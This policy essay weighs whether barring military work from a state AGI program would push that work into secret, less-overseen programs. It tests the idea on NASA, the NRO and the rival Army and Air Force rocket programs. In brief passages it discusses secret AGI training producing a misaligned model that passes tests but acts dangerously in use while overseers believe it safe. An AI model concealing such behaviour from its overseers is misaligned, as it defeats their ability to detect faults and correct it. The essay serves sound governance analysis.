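# The displacement argument against keeping a state AI program civilian

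## The argument and how to test it

A state AGI program is a government-funded and government-directed effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Several writers on AI policy have proposed one, and some want it to be civilian. A civilian firewall is a rule, in statute, charter or firm policy, that bars an organisation from weapons or other military work. The displacement argument against putting such a firewall around a state AGI program is that armed forces would still want the barred work, so it would continue in a separate program that is more secret and less closely overseen. If so, the firewall would keep military work out of the civilian program but leave the public worse protected.

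### Proposals for a state program

The plainest American proposal is modeled on a weapons project. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They asked Congress to give the executive branch broad multiyear authority to contract with AI, cloud and data center companies. They also wanted the defense secretary to give AI suppliers a "DX" rating, the highest priority in the system that lets the US government put its orders ahead of a supplier's other orders. They named no agency to run the program and set no limit on its military use.

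In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), Chessen, a former diplomat, and Martell, a former chief AI officer of the Defense Department, replied that the Apollo program would be a better model than the Manhattan Project. By their figures, each project cost about 0.4 percent of US output a year, or some $100 billion today. But the Manhattan Project was classified, military-led and aimed at a single device, while Apollo was public, civilian-led and useful to many industries. The program they propose would fund safety research, energy supply, shared data and civilian uses such as health care and education.

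Other versions are international. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, sketched a "CERN for AI", named after the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva. Countries and companies would pool their resources in one development effort "for civilian rather than military purposes". They would secure the chips and data centers, work out how to make the systems safe, and only then scale them up and share the results. A European blueprint, by Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues (2025), in *Building CERN for AI*, puts the cost at €30–35 billion over three years and gives two independent expert boards the job of checking the institution's work in public. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty based on Intelsat, the intergovernmental body for communications satellites. The United States would hold 52 percent of the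 votes. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, among them any release of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. (Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run and retrain the model.)

These plans differ in how firmly they exclude military work. Brundage's is civilian by definition, though he has doubts about that requirement. Chessen and Martell want civilian leadership but call leadership in defense applications necessary, so their plan does not exclude military work. Forethought's draft treaty aims to prevent "destructive or destabilising applications" of AI but does not explicitly bar weapons work. The only institutions that have adopted wording to exclude military work are outside AI. The CERN Convention of 1954, for example, provides that "the Organization shall have no concern with work for military requirements".

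### Reasons for a firewall

Of the reasons for keeping research civilian, openness has the longest record. Universities and laboratories call rules that require this civil clauses. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) traces them to the aftermath of the Second World War, when German institutions wanted to break with their part in the Nazi war effort. The Science Council of Japan pledged in 1950 never to take up research for war and repeated the pledge in 1967. In 2017 it criticised a defense ministry fund for university research because the ministry would intervene in the work. It asked instead for more money in civilian fields, where scientists could direct their own research and publish without restriction. Altmann and colleagues go further and argue that only purely civilian projects can guarantee the whole world free access to results.

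For AI, that claim needs a qualification, because a program that published its weights would make them available to everyone. Brundage argues that the weights must stay secret but the project as a whole need not. He thinks too much secrecy would weaken the project's security by shutting out technical criticism. A firewall might therefore protect outside scientists' access to the methods, test results and decisions.

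A second reason is trust, at home and abroad. Brundage wants government agencies to test the project's defenses but warns that the national security state should not capture the project, or appear to. Foreign partners would have little reason to join a project that might be arming one of its members. For trust at home, Chessen and Martell use the example of nuclear power, which by their count has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years. They say it lost the public's trust because people associated it with nuclear weapons and feared radiation. The analogy is loose, since cost and foreign accidents also held nuclear power back.

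There is less evidence on recruitment. Forethought suggests that the best American researchers may be reluctant to work for a government project, and that an international one would attract more of them and make them more willing to accept tiresome security rules. This supports including foreign partners, but it supports a bar on weapons only if military work is one reason for the researchers' reluctance.

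Chessen and Martell also expect a Manhattan-style program to provoke a militarized race with China, and a program that the government presents as peaceful science to lower that risk. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high if the US government races to build advanced AI, and list an arms race among the drawbacks. But these ratings are their own judgments about a national project that seeks dominance, and they do not compare projects with and without a firewall. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests that merging Western projects might by itself prompt China to speed up. A civilian charter may not do much to reassure Chinese planners who see the United States pool its computing power.

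### The displacement argument in five premises

The argument has five steps, and it fails if any one of them fails.

1. Military demand persists. The armed forces and intelligence agencies go on wanting advanced AI after the firewall is in place.
2. The bar sends the work elsewhere. Another organisation takes up work that the civilian program would otherwise have done.
3. The new home is more secret than the civilian program would have been with the work inside it.
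4. The new home is less overseen. Oversight here means review by people outside the program who can see its work and can stop or change it, such as legislators, auditors and courts.
5. The harm from the displaced work outweighs what the firewall gains in trust, openness, recruitment and slower racing.

Neither the proposals above nor the critiques contain this whole chain. Brundage comes closest. He calls military use one of the parts of his plan he is least sure about, and suggests that perhaps the project should allow defensive military work. He also worries about secret frontier projects outside the collaboration, but he does not say that excluding military work would cause them, which is the step the displacement argument depends on.

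*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, which Daniel Kokotajlo published with the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is the fullest source on the danger of secrecy. He argues that a secret project would leave a few dozen people to judge whether the newest systems could be trusted. A similarly small group of company leaders and executive-branch officials would read their reports and decide which warnings to act on. The White House would hesitate to bring in outside experts because each one might leak information. He thinks the most likely result is a very capable system that is misaligned (it pursues goals its makers did not intend) while those in charge believe it is safe. Even if the system were safe, the same few people would hold unprecedented power. He cites the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress, partly for fear of losing funding, but failed to hide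 it from the Soviet Union.

Kokotajlo's account supports the claim that secrecy is dangerous, but it gives less support to the claim that a firewall produces secrecy. He expects secrecy to arise by default, in a private company with White House backing and no firewall. If he is right, the civilian program might be nearly as closed as the military one, and moving work between them would change little.

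The least contested step is that demand for military work persists, but Brundage suggests that a successful collaboration would reduce each member's need for costly military AI, because its rivals would pose less of a threat. The record of civil clauses gives him mixed support. In Japan, 65 years after the scientists' first pledge, the defense ministry began to fund university research directly. At DESY, a German accelerator laboratory whose guiding principles commit it to peaceful research, the directors opened a discussion in June 2024 on whether to allow military work, and opponents launched a petition. Demand lasted in both places, but it put pressure on the bar against military work itself. This differs from displacement, because the bar may give way before the work needs to move elsewhere.

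Military work can also move elsewhere only if another program has the means to do it. Frontier AI takes many scarce chips, and a government could restrict who uses them. The treaty drafted by Forethought would let members train a model with more than 10^27 computing operations only with the project's approval. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that the US government might reach a similar result at home through the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct industrial supplies to national defense, although lawyers dispute how far those powers extend. If the civilian project had a real monopoly of this kind, a military program could not easily train its own frontier model, but it could still retrain a copy of the civilian one if someone gave it the weights. How much work moves therefore depends partly on policy, and a firewall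 allows more displacement if chips and weights are left uncontrolled.

Secrecy and weak oversight need separate treatment because a program can have one without the other. A special access program, which is a US classified program with stricter access limits than ordinary secret or top secret work, may still answer to a few legislators who can cut its funding, while a public program may have an advisory board with no power to stop anything. For a centralized government project, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts whom Congress would empower to approve or refuse the training of new models, along with specialised internal auditors and a way for staff to dissent anonymously. The board would count as oversight in the sense used here if its members were independent of the project's leaders, but the internal auditors would not. She takes no position on whether the government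 should centralize AGI work, and her design does not require the project to be civilian.

Having one program do both kinds of work would avoid displacement, but it would also concentrate more power in one place. Forethought points out that a single project leaves fewer outside experts with the skill and incentive to expose malpractice. It judges, with much uncertainty, that centralizing Western AGI work would probably do more harm than good. A second program could supply some of those experts, but they would be little help if their security clearances prevented them from speaking out.

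### Three look-alikes

Displacement means that work barred from one organisation reappears in another because of the bar. A secret military program alongside a public civilian one is weak evidence of displacement, because the two could have come to coexist in at least three other ways.

The most common alternative explanation is that the military work came first. When a legislature founds a civilian agency next to a military program that is already running, the firewall may only record an existing division of labour. This needs checking for the National Reconnaissance Office, the secret agency that ran American spy satellites alongside the civilian space agency NASA. It would also need checking for any firewall that Congress adopted now, since the US armed forces already buy and build AI. Growth in a military program after a firewall took effect is weak evidence of displacement, because the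 program might have grown anyway. The test should compare the program with what it would have become without the firewall.

Rivalry between military services can also produce a parallel program, meaning any second program that does similar work at the same time. An army and an air force may each build a missile because each wants the budget and the mission. No rule has pushed the work out of either service, so lifting a civilian firewall elsewhere would not merge their programs.

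The last practice that resembles displacement is cover, a public civilian explanation that officials use to hide a secret activity. For example, an intelligence agency might launch a spy satellite and describe it as a scientific mission. The civilian label makes the military work harder to see, and critics of firewalls may fairly count that as a harm. But a government can use cover where no firewall exists. If the civilian agency itself does the hidden work, the firewall has failed outright and the work has not moved.

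### An illustrative model

A simple calculation shows how much displacement would make a firewall counterproductive. It covers only the barred work. Suppose that work would produce some number of serious faults, such as a model that behaves well in tests and dangerously in use. Let *p* be the chance that outsiders catch such a fault if the work is done in the civilian program, and *q* the chance if it is done in a separate military program. Let *d* be the displacement rate, the share of the barred work that is done elsewhere because of the bar, from 0 (all of it lapses) to 1 (all of it moves).

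Without a firewall, all the work happens in the civilian program and a share 1 − *p* of the faults goes uncaught. With a firewall, the share *d* moves and leaves *d*(1 − *q*) uncaught, while the rest of the work lapses and produces no faults. The firewall therefore leaves fewer uncaught faults when

*d* < (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*).

If *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.3, the threshold is 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57, so the firewall does harm when more than about 57% of the barred work moves. But an estimate of 0.6 may come from a civilian program without weapons work. The relevant *p* is the one for a program that includes the weapons work, which is likely to bring classification. If that cuts *p* to 0.35, the threshold rises to 0.65/0.7, or about 0.93, and the firewall does harm only when nearly all the work moves. The table gives the results for every 100 faults that the barred work would produce if none of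 it lapsed.

| Displacement rate | Uncaught, with firewall | Uncaught, no firewall, *p* = 0.6 | Uncaught, no firewall, *p* = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 21 | 40 | 65 |
| 0.57 | 40 | 40 | 65 |
| 0.80 | 56 | 40 | 65 |
| 0.93 | 65 | 40 | 65 |
| 1.00 | 70 | 40 | 65 |

At a displacement rate of 0.8, the two cases give opposite verdicts, although the military program is the same in both. Showing that most of the work would move is therefore not enough to show that the firewall is a mistake. If classification lowered *p* to *q*, the firewall could not do worse on this measure even if all the work moved.

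All these inputs are invented, and nobody has measured *p* or *q* for an AI program. The model treats every fault as equally harmful. It also counts lapsed work as pure gain, which a defense ministry would dispute, and leaves out the possibility that a separate program grows larger than the work it took over.

The most important omission is the effect of classification on the rest of the civilian program. If weapons work brings in guards, clearances and limits on publication, outsiders may catch fewer faults in the medical and scientific work too. Suppose their chance of catching a fault there also falls from 0.6 to 0.35. Then even with total displacement, the firewall leaves fewer faults uncaught overall, provided that the program's other work produces more than a fifth as many faults as the barred work. (The firewall prevents 0.25 of an uncaught fault for each fault in the other work, and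 adds 0.05, the gap between 0.70 and 0.65, for each fault in the barred work.) Most of this advantage would disappear if managers could confine classification to one closed wing.

### Four questions for each case

History cannot supply the numbers, but it can show which of the premises have held before. Each case faces the same four questions.

1. **Was the military work there first?** The evidence is in the dates of authorisations, budgets and contracts. Work that was already under way when the bar took effect cannot count as displaced, though a later expansion might.
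2. **Did barred work move or lapse?** A move leaves traces, such as staff, contracts or facilities that pass to another organisation, or officials who cite the bar as their reason for starting again elsewhere. Lapsed work is harder to see, and a count of surviving military programs will miss it, which makes displacement look more common than it is.
3. **Did it become more secret?** Here the comparison is with how the civilian organisation would have handled the same work. Weapons research might have been classified wherever it sat.
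4. **Was it less overseen?** This depends on who outside the program could see the work, and whether they had the power to stop or change it. An overseer who had that power on paper and never learned of the program does not count.

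## NASA and the secret National Reconnaissance Office

In 1958 Congress created a civilian agency, NASA, to run most American activities in space, and left the military ones to the Department of Defense. Three years later the Pentagon and the CIA set up the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO) to run the country's spy satellites, and the government kept the office's existence secret until 1992. A closer look at the dates removes most of the impression that this was a clear case of displacement. The secret and civilian programs also affected each other in ways that the displacement argument leaves out.

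### How the Space Act divided the work

In section 102(b) of NASA's *National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 (Unamended)* (1958), Congress declared that space activities "shall be the responsibility of, and shall be directed by, a civilian agency". It gave the Department of Defense the work "peculiar to or primarily associated with" developing weapons, running military operations or defending the country, along with the research that work needed. The president would decide which agency was responsible for a project.

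This loose civilian firewall kept NASA from directing military work but not from helping with it. Congress listed sharing discoveries of military value with the defense agencies among NASA's objectives. The president could let NASA and the military work on the same activity at once, and military officers could serve at NASA on loan. Eisenhower (1958) wrote in *Special Message to the Congress Relative to Space Science and Exploration* that he expected the new agency to do research for "strictly military" purposes. Its predecessor, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), had long done the same for the armed services.

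Eisenhower at first wanted all space work in the Pentagon's new Advanced Research Projects Agency rather than a civilian agency, to avoid duplication, according to *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office* (Laurie 2001), a history written for the NRO. He thought the most pressing needs were military, above all a replacement for the U-2, a spy plane whose flights over Soviet territory violated international law. Vice President Nixon and James Killian, the White House science adviser, changed his mind. They doubted that one Pentagon agency could run both open science and classified military projects. Killian also thought the United States would benefit from doing as much as possible in public.

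In March 1958, Killian, Brundage and Rockefeller compared possible arrangements for the space program in a memorandum to the president, *Organization for Civil Space Programs* (1958). At a White House meeting that day, Eisenhower and his advisers rejected both a combined civilian and military program and one run wholly by the Defense Department, according to Goodpaster's record, *Eisenhower and Advisers Plan a Civilian Space Agency and Define NASA's Relationship* (1958). In a message to Congress a month later, Eisenhower gave reasons that resemble those for a civilian AI program: space exploration would add to knowledge, it needed the cooperation of scientists at home and abroad, and a civilian setting would show that the country wanted space used for peaceful ends.

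According to Laurie, however, Killian also wanted a strong military program to continue in the Pentagon, less public than NASA's and perhaps entirely covert. In 1955 a panel that he chaired had already recommended launching a scientific satellite to establish a right to fly over other countries, which spy satellites would need. So the men who designed the civilian agency expected a secret program to run beside it, and thought that open science would make spying from orbit easier to defend. A critic could fairly call that a mild form of cover, but it is not displacement, because they planned the two programs together.

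### The order of events

The Air Force issued a formal requirement for a reconnaissance satellite in March 1955. Its project, WS-117L, had a full development plan by April 1956. Haines's *National Reconnaissance Office*, another official history, gives the target as a working system by late 1963 for nearly $115 million. Money was short until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Killian and Edwin Land, the inventor of the instant camera, then urged Eisenhower to give one small part of WS-117L to the team that had built the U-2. This part was a satellite that would drop its exposed film back to Earth in a capsule. Eisenhower approved the project, soon named Corona, on 7 February 1958. The CIA bought the cameras and handled security, and the Air Force supplied the rockets.

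| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1955 | Air Force issues its requirement for a reconnaissance satellite |
| April 1956 | Air Force completes the WS-117L development plan |
| 7 February 1958 | Eisenhower approves Corona |
| 29 July 1958 | Eisenhower signs the Space Act |
| 1 October 1958 | NASA opens |
| 1 May 1960 | Soviet Union shoots down a U-2 |
| August 1960 | Corona returns its first pictures |
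| 6 September 1961 | Pentagon and CIA found the NRO |
| 1 October 1978 | President Carter acknowledges satellite reconnaissance |
| 18 September 1992 | Pentagon acknowledges the NRO |

WS-117L was more than two years old when the Space Act became law, and Corona was nearly six months old and already covert. Neither can have moved out of NASA, which did not yet exist. If anything, projects moved into NASA in 1958. Eisenhower told the Pentagon to review its space projects and recommend which ones the new agency should take, and the Act gave him four years to transfer them. The displacement argument concerns military work pushed out of a civilian agency, but the law moved civilian work out of the Pentagon.

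Haines points to one way in which NASA's civilian status still affected what came later. When NASA took over human spaceflight, the Air Force lost a mission it had wanted, and its strategic role was already shrinking as missiles displaced the bomber. It therefore held on harder to reconnaissance, which worsened its quarrel with the CIA over control of the satellites. On this account, NASA's creation helped shape the secret program's internal politics, but the program would have existed without NASA.

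The weather satellites are closer to an example of displacement. In 1961 NASA and the Department of Commerce were responsible for developing weather satellites for both civilian and military users. Joseph Charyk, the Air Force under secretary who became the NRO's first director, needed forecasts of cloud cover so that Corona would not waste film. He did not believe the civilian program would deliver them in time, so he started a separate and more secret program. Its first successful satellite went up in August 1962, and four were in orbit by 1964, when the first satellite of the civilian operational system had still not flown. But no rule had barred NASA from the work. Charyk started his own program because he was tired of the civilian program's long reviews, and he would have had the same motive if a single agency with equally slow reviews had run everything.

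### Why the satellites became secret

The history of SAMOS, the camera satellite that grew out of WS-117L, is good evidence that NASA's charter did not cause the secrecy. Eisenhower ordered that its existence stay unclassified, although its pictures, operations and any work on sharper cameras were secret. Richelson (2003), in *Civilians, Spies, and Blue Suits*, notes that *Aviation Week* reported a change in its management in 1960 as ordinary news, and that the Pentagon's public telephone directory of April 1961 listed the SAMOS director. By the autumn of 1961 the Pentagon had stopped acknowledging SAMOS launches. Section 102(b) had not changed in the meantime, but there was a new president and the Soviet Union had shot down a U-2.

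The loss of the U-2 ended American flights over Soviet territory and humiliated Eisenhower. Richelson (2008) writes in *Out of the Black* that Kennedy and his advisers feared a repeat in orbit, because Soviet leaders might feel compelled to attack American satellites if the United States openly admitted to photographing the Soviet Union from space. Eisenhower had worried about this too. When the Navy launched Grab, a satellite that picked up Soviet radar signals, he had to personally approve each use of it over Soviet territory.

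The methods of secrecy were older than NASA. The CIA had paid for the U-2 with funds its director could spend without telling Congress what they were for. Richard Bissell, who ran the project and then Corona, mailed the first check in a plain envelope to the home of Lockheed's program manager, according to Laurie.

The NRO was largely a response to rivalry within the government. Outside advisers suspected that the Air Force wanted SAMOS for its own purposes, and by 1961 the Army and Navy wanted satellites too. In July 1961 Charyk gave Defense Secretary Robert McNamara a paper proposing a covert joint office. According to Richelson's summary, Charyk argued that new officials did not understand arrangements their predecessors had deliberately left unwritten or vague, and that satellite mapping was drawing in more agencies. He also argued that the publicly known satellites had become a political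 liability, and that only central control would keep their handling consistent with that of the secret ones. None of this concerned NASA's charter. A letter between the Pentagon and the CIA on 6 September 1961 founded the office, and the two then fought over it until a fourth agreement in August 1965.

Secrecy spread from reconnaissance to other military space programs. In March 1962 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defense secretary, issued a directive that classified the details of every military space program at the Secret level or above. According to Richelson (2007), in *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976*, the reasoning was that if the Pentagon hid only some of its launches, it would draw attention to the ones it hid.

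This episode counts in favor of the Space Act. The Pentagon protected one secret program by making all its space programs secret, including those that didn't need protection. If it had also run the scientific satellites and the Moon program, officials could have applied the same reasoning to them, though they might not have, since prestige was one purpose of going to the Moon. This kind of spread in secrecy made the most difference in the illustrative model above, where classifying the barred work also hid the civilian work from outsiders.

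### Cover stories, cameras and limits on NASA

The Act only partly protected NASA from this secrecy. David (2015), in *NASA's Secret Relationships*, used declassified documents to show that the agency worked with military and intelligence programs from its first months, and that secrecy, equipment and people passed in both directions between NASA and those programs.

The U-2 is the best-known example. Hugh Dryden, the director of NACA, helped the CIA develop the cover story that the aircraft did weather research, and met officials about it as early as March 1956. NASA absorbed NACA in 1958 and kept up the story until the shoot-down exposed it. NASA's role then became less public. Dryden, by then NASA's deputy administrator, advised the CIA in 1962 on a cover story for the A-12, the planned successor to the U-2. In 1963 Robert Seamans, another senior NASA official, became a consultant to an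 interagency committee on cover stories for reconnaissance craft.

NACA did military research openly and still lent its name to the U-2 cover story, so this kind of cover did not depend on a civilian firewall. The government also had cover stories that did not need NASA. It launched Corona under the name Discoverer, supposedly a scientific satellite series. A firewall may even make such cover riskier, because an agency that has promised to be peaceful and open has more to lose when the story is exposed.

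NASA also gained from the relationship. To choose landing sites for Apollo, it needed better pictures of the Moon than ordinary cameras could take, and in 1961 it began asking for reconnaissance equipment. On 28 August 1963 the Pentagon, the CIA and NASA signed a top secret agreement on the use of classified cameras in lunar probes. An annex set classification levels for about 40 types of information. The winning design for the Lunar Orbiter probes carried a camera from a canceled version of SAMOS. In 1964, after security officials began to doubt that NASA could keep the open and secret contracts separate, the NRO took over buying the hardware and supplied it to NASA as classified government equipment. Five Lunar Orbiters flew in 1966 and 1967 and took the pictures NASA needed.

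The NRO restricted NASA's photography of the Earth. An agreement of August 1965 limited the resolution of NASA's imaging sensors to the equivalent of 20 metres from low orbit, too coarse to pick out a car or a small building. NASA also had to tell the NRO about its "reconnaissance-related activities", which the agreement defined broadly. That December, after some photographs from the Gemini V mission had alarmed the NRO, the director of the CIA set up a review of astronauts' pictures. Until the Apollo-Soyuz flight of 1975, intelligence officials examined the pictures before NASA could release them. From 1968 NASA also had to submit its planned photographic experiments before each mission. David found very little information on which images the officials withheld.

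Intelligence officials justified the restrictions by arguing that published pictures of sensitive sites might revive Soviet attempts to restrict observation from space, and that a good civilian camera would reveal what American spy cameras could do. It is hard to say how much science the restrictions prevented. In April 1966 the Bureau of the Budget (1966) told the secretary of state that interest was growing in peaceful uses for reconnaissance-type satellites. The interagency committee that studied the question supported a carefully managed civilian program but kept the 20-metre limit. Landsat, NASA's first series of satellites for systematic imaging of the land, began flying in 1972 with cameras whose images were much coarser than the limit allowed. In 1978 President Carter allowed resolutions as fine as 10 metres, case by case. The 1965 agreement was top secret, so scientists outside the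 government could not argue against it.

NASA won some of these disputes. The Pentagon wanted satellites to measure the shape of the Earth to help it aim missiles, and NASA refused to join the program until the Pentagon agreed to leave most of the data unclassified. In the 1970s NASA rejected demands to encrypt radar measurements from two ocean satellites, though it agreed to restrict data from regions where Soviet missile submarines operated. President Carter settled that dispute in 1977 by ordering the release of all the data. An agency without a duty to publish would have had less reason to resist.

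These arrangements weaken the illustrative model's assumption that outsiders can see the civilian program's work as well as before once military work is done elsewhere. NASA remained much more open than the NRO, but the NRO could restrict what NASA built and review what it published. The same could happen to a civilian AI program. If a military program used similar models, its security officers would care what the civilian program published about those models' weaknesses.

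### What Congress knew

Congress knew little about aerial reconnaissance even before the NRO existed. By Laurie's count, fewer than 350 people in the CIA, the administration, the Air Force, Lockheed and Congress knew of the U-2's existence and purpose before May 1960. Most members of Congress, which had funded the CIA, learned of the aircraft when the Soviet Union shot one down.

The Space Act did little to close this gap. It required NASA to report on its work twice a year and the president to send Congress an annual account of every agency's space activities. But section 206(d) kept classified information out of both unless the president declassified it. Congress therefore received regular public reports that covered NASA but omitted the NRO.

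Formally, the CIA subcommittees of the two armed services committees oversaw intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight of Intelligence* calls their responsibility nominal and says Congress generally trusted the agencies to regulate themselves. In the 1960s a handful of senior members of the armed services and appropriations committees knew about the satellites. Other members of Congress voted for the money without knowing what it was for. Even a powerful committee could have trouble learning more. Members of the House Armed Services Committee demanded a full briefing on the Manned Orbiting Laboratory, an Air Force space station with a secret reconnaissance mission. *The Rivers Committee and MOL* (1969), an internal National Reconnaissance Office memorandum about their demand, calls the situation "impossible".

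Some insiders had the same difficulty. Haines reports that John McCone, who led the CIA from 1961 to 1965 and shared responsibility for the reconnaissance program, complained that he "never knew the first damn thing" about the NRO's budget. If McCone could not track the spending, a congressional subcommittee had little chance of doing so.

Review inside the executive branch was more effective. In May 1960 George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, warned him that meeting every proposed requirement for SAMOS would cost $5–10 billion a year, which he called "simply absurd". A panel led by Killian and Land then examined the program, and in August Eisenhower accepted its advice to concentrate on returning film and to simplify the management. From 1965 the president's science adviser sat on the committee that supervised the NRO. These scientists could see the work and get it changed, so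 they count as overseers in the sense used here. But they were few, served at the president's pleasure, and could not tell the public what they found.

The press was slow to notice the NRO. *The New York Times* mentioned it briefly in 1971. *The Washington Post* published the first major article in December 1973, after a congressional report had disclosed the name by mistake. For some years the Pentagon confirmed the office's existence to reporters who asked, but it later stopped. The Department of Defense officially acknowledged the NRO in its *Memorandum for Correspondents* (1992), a single page that named the office's leaders, described its mission and said that no other information about it was declassified.

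The two best-known disputes came after that. In August 1994 leaders of the Senate intelligence committee revealed that the NRO was building a headquarters in Chantilly, Virginia, for more than $300 million. They complained that the NRO had never made the full cost clear in its budget requests. The NRO replied that it had supplied the information. A joint review by the Pentagon and the CIA found no intent to mislead Congress but criticised the way the office had presented the project. The next year it emerged that the NRO had built up unspent funds. Early reports put them at more than $1 billion, and later accounting raised the figure to nearly $4 billion. The director of the CIA and the defense secretary removed the NRO's director and deputy director in February 1996.

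By then Congress had had permanent intelligence committees for almost two decades. Their members had the clearances and legal authority to ask about the NRO's spending, yet they had trouble tracking the cost of a large building in its budget. A NASA headquarters at that price would have appeared in a public budget, where reporters and rival contractors could have questioned it. Both disputes, however, were about money. They revealed poor accounting, but nobody found that the NRO had used its satellites for a purpose Congress had forbidden. The committees did eventually force the building's disclosure, which their predecessors in the 1960s could hardly have done.

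### Results, and arguments for more openness

The secret program's pictures were undoubtedly important. Eleven Corona launches had failed by May 1960, but the first successful mission, that August, produced more pictures of the Soviet Union in one day than four years of U-2 flights had. American reconnaissance showed that the "missile gap", a supposed Soviet lead that had alarmed Washington, did not exist. The satellites later allowed the two governments to check compliance with arms control treaties. Haines cites estimates that the NRO produced nearly 90 percent of intelligence data on the Soviet Union during much of the Cold War, and credits its fast purchasing with saving about a year on each new system. His figures deserve some caution because he was the NRO's own historian and worked largely from records that outsiders could not check.

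This record matters for the fifth premise of the displacement argument, that the harm from the displaced work outweighs the benefits of the firewall. Secret military work can make the public safer, since a government that knows how few missiles its rival has is less likely to panic. The record gives less support for hiding the NRO's existence, because Corona's breakthrough came a year before the office was created, when Eisenhower still let the public know that SAMOS existed.

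Secrecy also hindered the program's users. In January 1962 the senior Pentagon representative at the government's photographic interpretation center complained that military analysts outside the center were not allowed to know about a new Corona camera, so they could not prepare to interpret its pictures. He wrote that national security had "already suffered materially" because of a doubtful rule.

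Officials with full access disagreed about the policy for years. The earliest dissenter in the documents Richelson collected is Richard Leghorn, head of the company that made Corona's camera. He argued in 1959 that secrecy made the satellites look like espionage, the "worst possible" light in which to defend them. In 1961 a State Department official suggested showing Soviet officials a Corona picture. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, proposed in 1964 that an international body store photographs from both sides. A 1967 memorandum, probably from the CIA, recommended considering admitting openly that American satellites could make out details of 3 to 10 feet, so that NASA and other civilian agencies could use the data.

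None of these proposals succeeded. According to Richelson's *Declassifying the “Fact of” Satellite Reconnaissance*, the Nixon administration considered acknowledging the satellites in 1972 to reassure the public that it could detect Soviet cheating on arms control, but Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, rejected the idea. In 1976 George Bush, then director of the CIA, asked President Ford to declassify the fact that the United States photographed the Earth from space, and President Carter did so in 1978. Stansfield Turner, Bush's successor, concluded that the NRO's existence did not meet the test for classification either, but it stayed classified for more than another decade.

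By the 1960s Soviet leaders knew about the satellites, and Nikita Khrushchev had spoken about them. The secrecy served more to spare both governments a public confrontation than to hide the satellites from Moscow. That was a serious purpose in 1961, so soon after the U-2 incident. As the danger receded, officials defended the policy on other grounds. In the early 1970s Richard Helms, then head of the CIA, resisted publicly naming the NRO because he feared a "slippery slope" to more damaging disclosures. A secret AI program might likewise stay secret long after the original reason for secrecy had gone, whether or not a civilian program existed beside it.

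### The four questions

The military work began before NASA, though some satellites came later. Eisenhower approved Gambit in 1960, two years after the Space Act, because Corona's pictures covered wide areas but lacked detail. Gambit was the next step in an existing military program, and there is no sign that anyone would have given it to NASA if the law had allowed it.

There is also no evidence that barred work moved elsewhere. No reconnaissance project, contract or team left NASA because of section 102(b), and no official is on record citing the section as a reason to start again elsewhere. Two NASA engineers did go to the CIA in 1964 to help analyse the Soviet space program, but they went on loan under an agreement between the agencies. Because NASA had no reconnaissance work to lose, the case gives no estimate of the displacement rate and cannot show that the rate would be low for an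 AI program. An AI program already doing military work when Congress imposed a firewall would differ from NASA in having such work to lose.

The NRO was far more secret than NASA, but the fairer comparison is with how NASA would have handled the same work. Spy satellites inside NASA would probably have been secret too. One hint is that NASA needed a top secret agreement to use reconnaissance cameras on the Lunar Orbiter, even to photograph the Moon. Running the spy satellite program inside NASA would also have brought its guards and clearances closer to the scientists.

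The displacement argument has its best support on oversight. For three decades, Congress could follow NASA's work and spending in a way it could not follow the NRO's. Some of that gap would have remained if NASA had run the satellites, since the CIA had already shown with the U-2 that it could hide a large project from almost all of Congress. But NASA answered to more committees and published its budget, and its leaders had to explain themselves in public. NASA would have found it harder to hide a $300 million building or a surplus of several billion dollars.

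## Parallel Army, Air Force and NASA rocket programs

In the 1950s and 1960s the United States paid for several rocket programs that did much the same work. The Army and the Air Force each built an intermediate-range missile. Once NASA existed, it and the Air Force each developed large launch vehicles and crewed spacecraft. Rivalry between the armed services, rather than displacement, explains most of the early duplication, and the largest transfer of staff was from the Army to NASA. In the 1970s the government tried the opposite policy and made one vehicle, the Space Shuttle, serve both civilian and military users.

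### Thor and Jupiter

Killian's 1955 panel, which recommended a scientific satellite, also concluded that the United States could put an intermediate-range missile, able to fly about 1,500 miles, into service sooner than an intercontinental one. The defense secretary, Charles Wilson, responded by starting two intermediate-range missile programs, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 443d NSC Meeting*. The Air Force's Thor was for use on land, and the Army's Jupiter, at first a joint project with the Navy, was for use on land or at sea. By the summer of 1956, warheads had improved so much that a missile four-tenths of Jupiter's size could carry the required payload, and engineers considered liquid fuel unsuitable for submarines. The Navy turned to a solid-fuel missile, Polaris, leaving the Army and the Air Force each building a land missile for the same job.

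Wilson tried to settle the matter in a November 1956 memorandum that gave the Air Force sole responsibility for operating land-based intermediate-range missiles and told the Army not to plan on operating any missile with a range above 200 miles. But he did not cancel Jupiter, so the Army went on developing a missile it was not allowed to operate. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Chrysler SM-78/PGM-19A Jupiter Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile* says the program continued as insurance in case Thor failed. Time's autumn 1957 article *The Big Miss in Missiles* adds that the Army hoped for a wider mission later.

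By Time's figures, each test firing cost $6 million and each of the two missiles had flown about half a dozen times, so the tests alone had cost roughly $70 million. The services also competed for the same scientists and kept technical secrets from one another. The Air Force's Matador and the Navy's Regulus were another such pair, with nearly the same range, speed and explosive power, and each had cost $200 million to develop.

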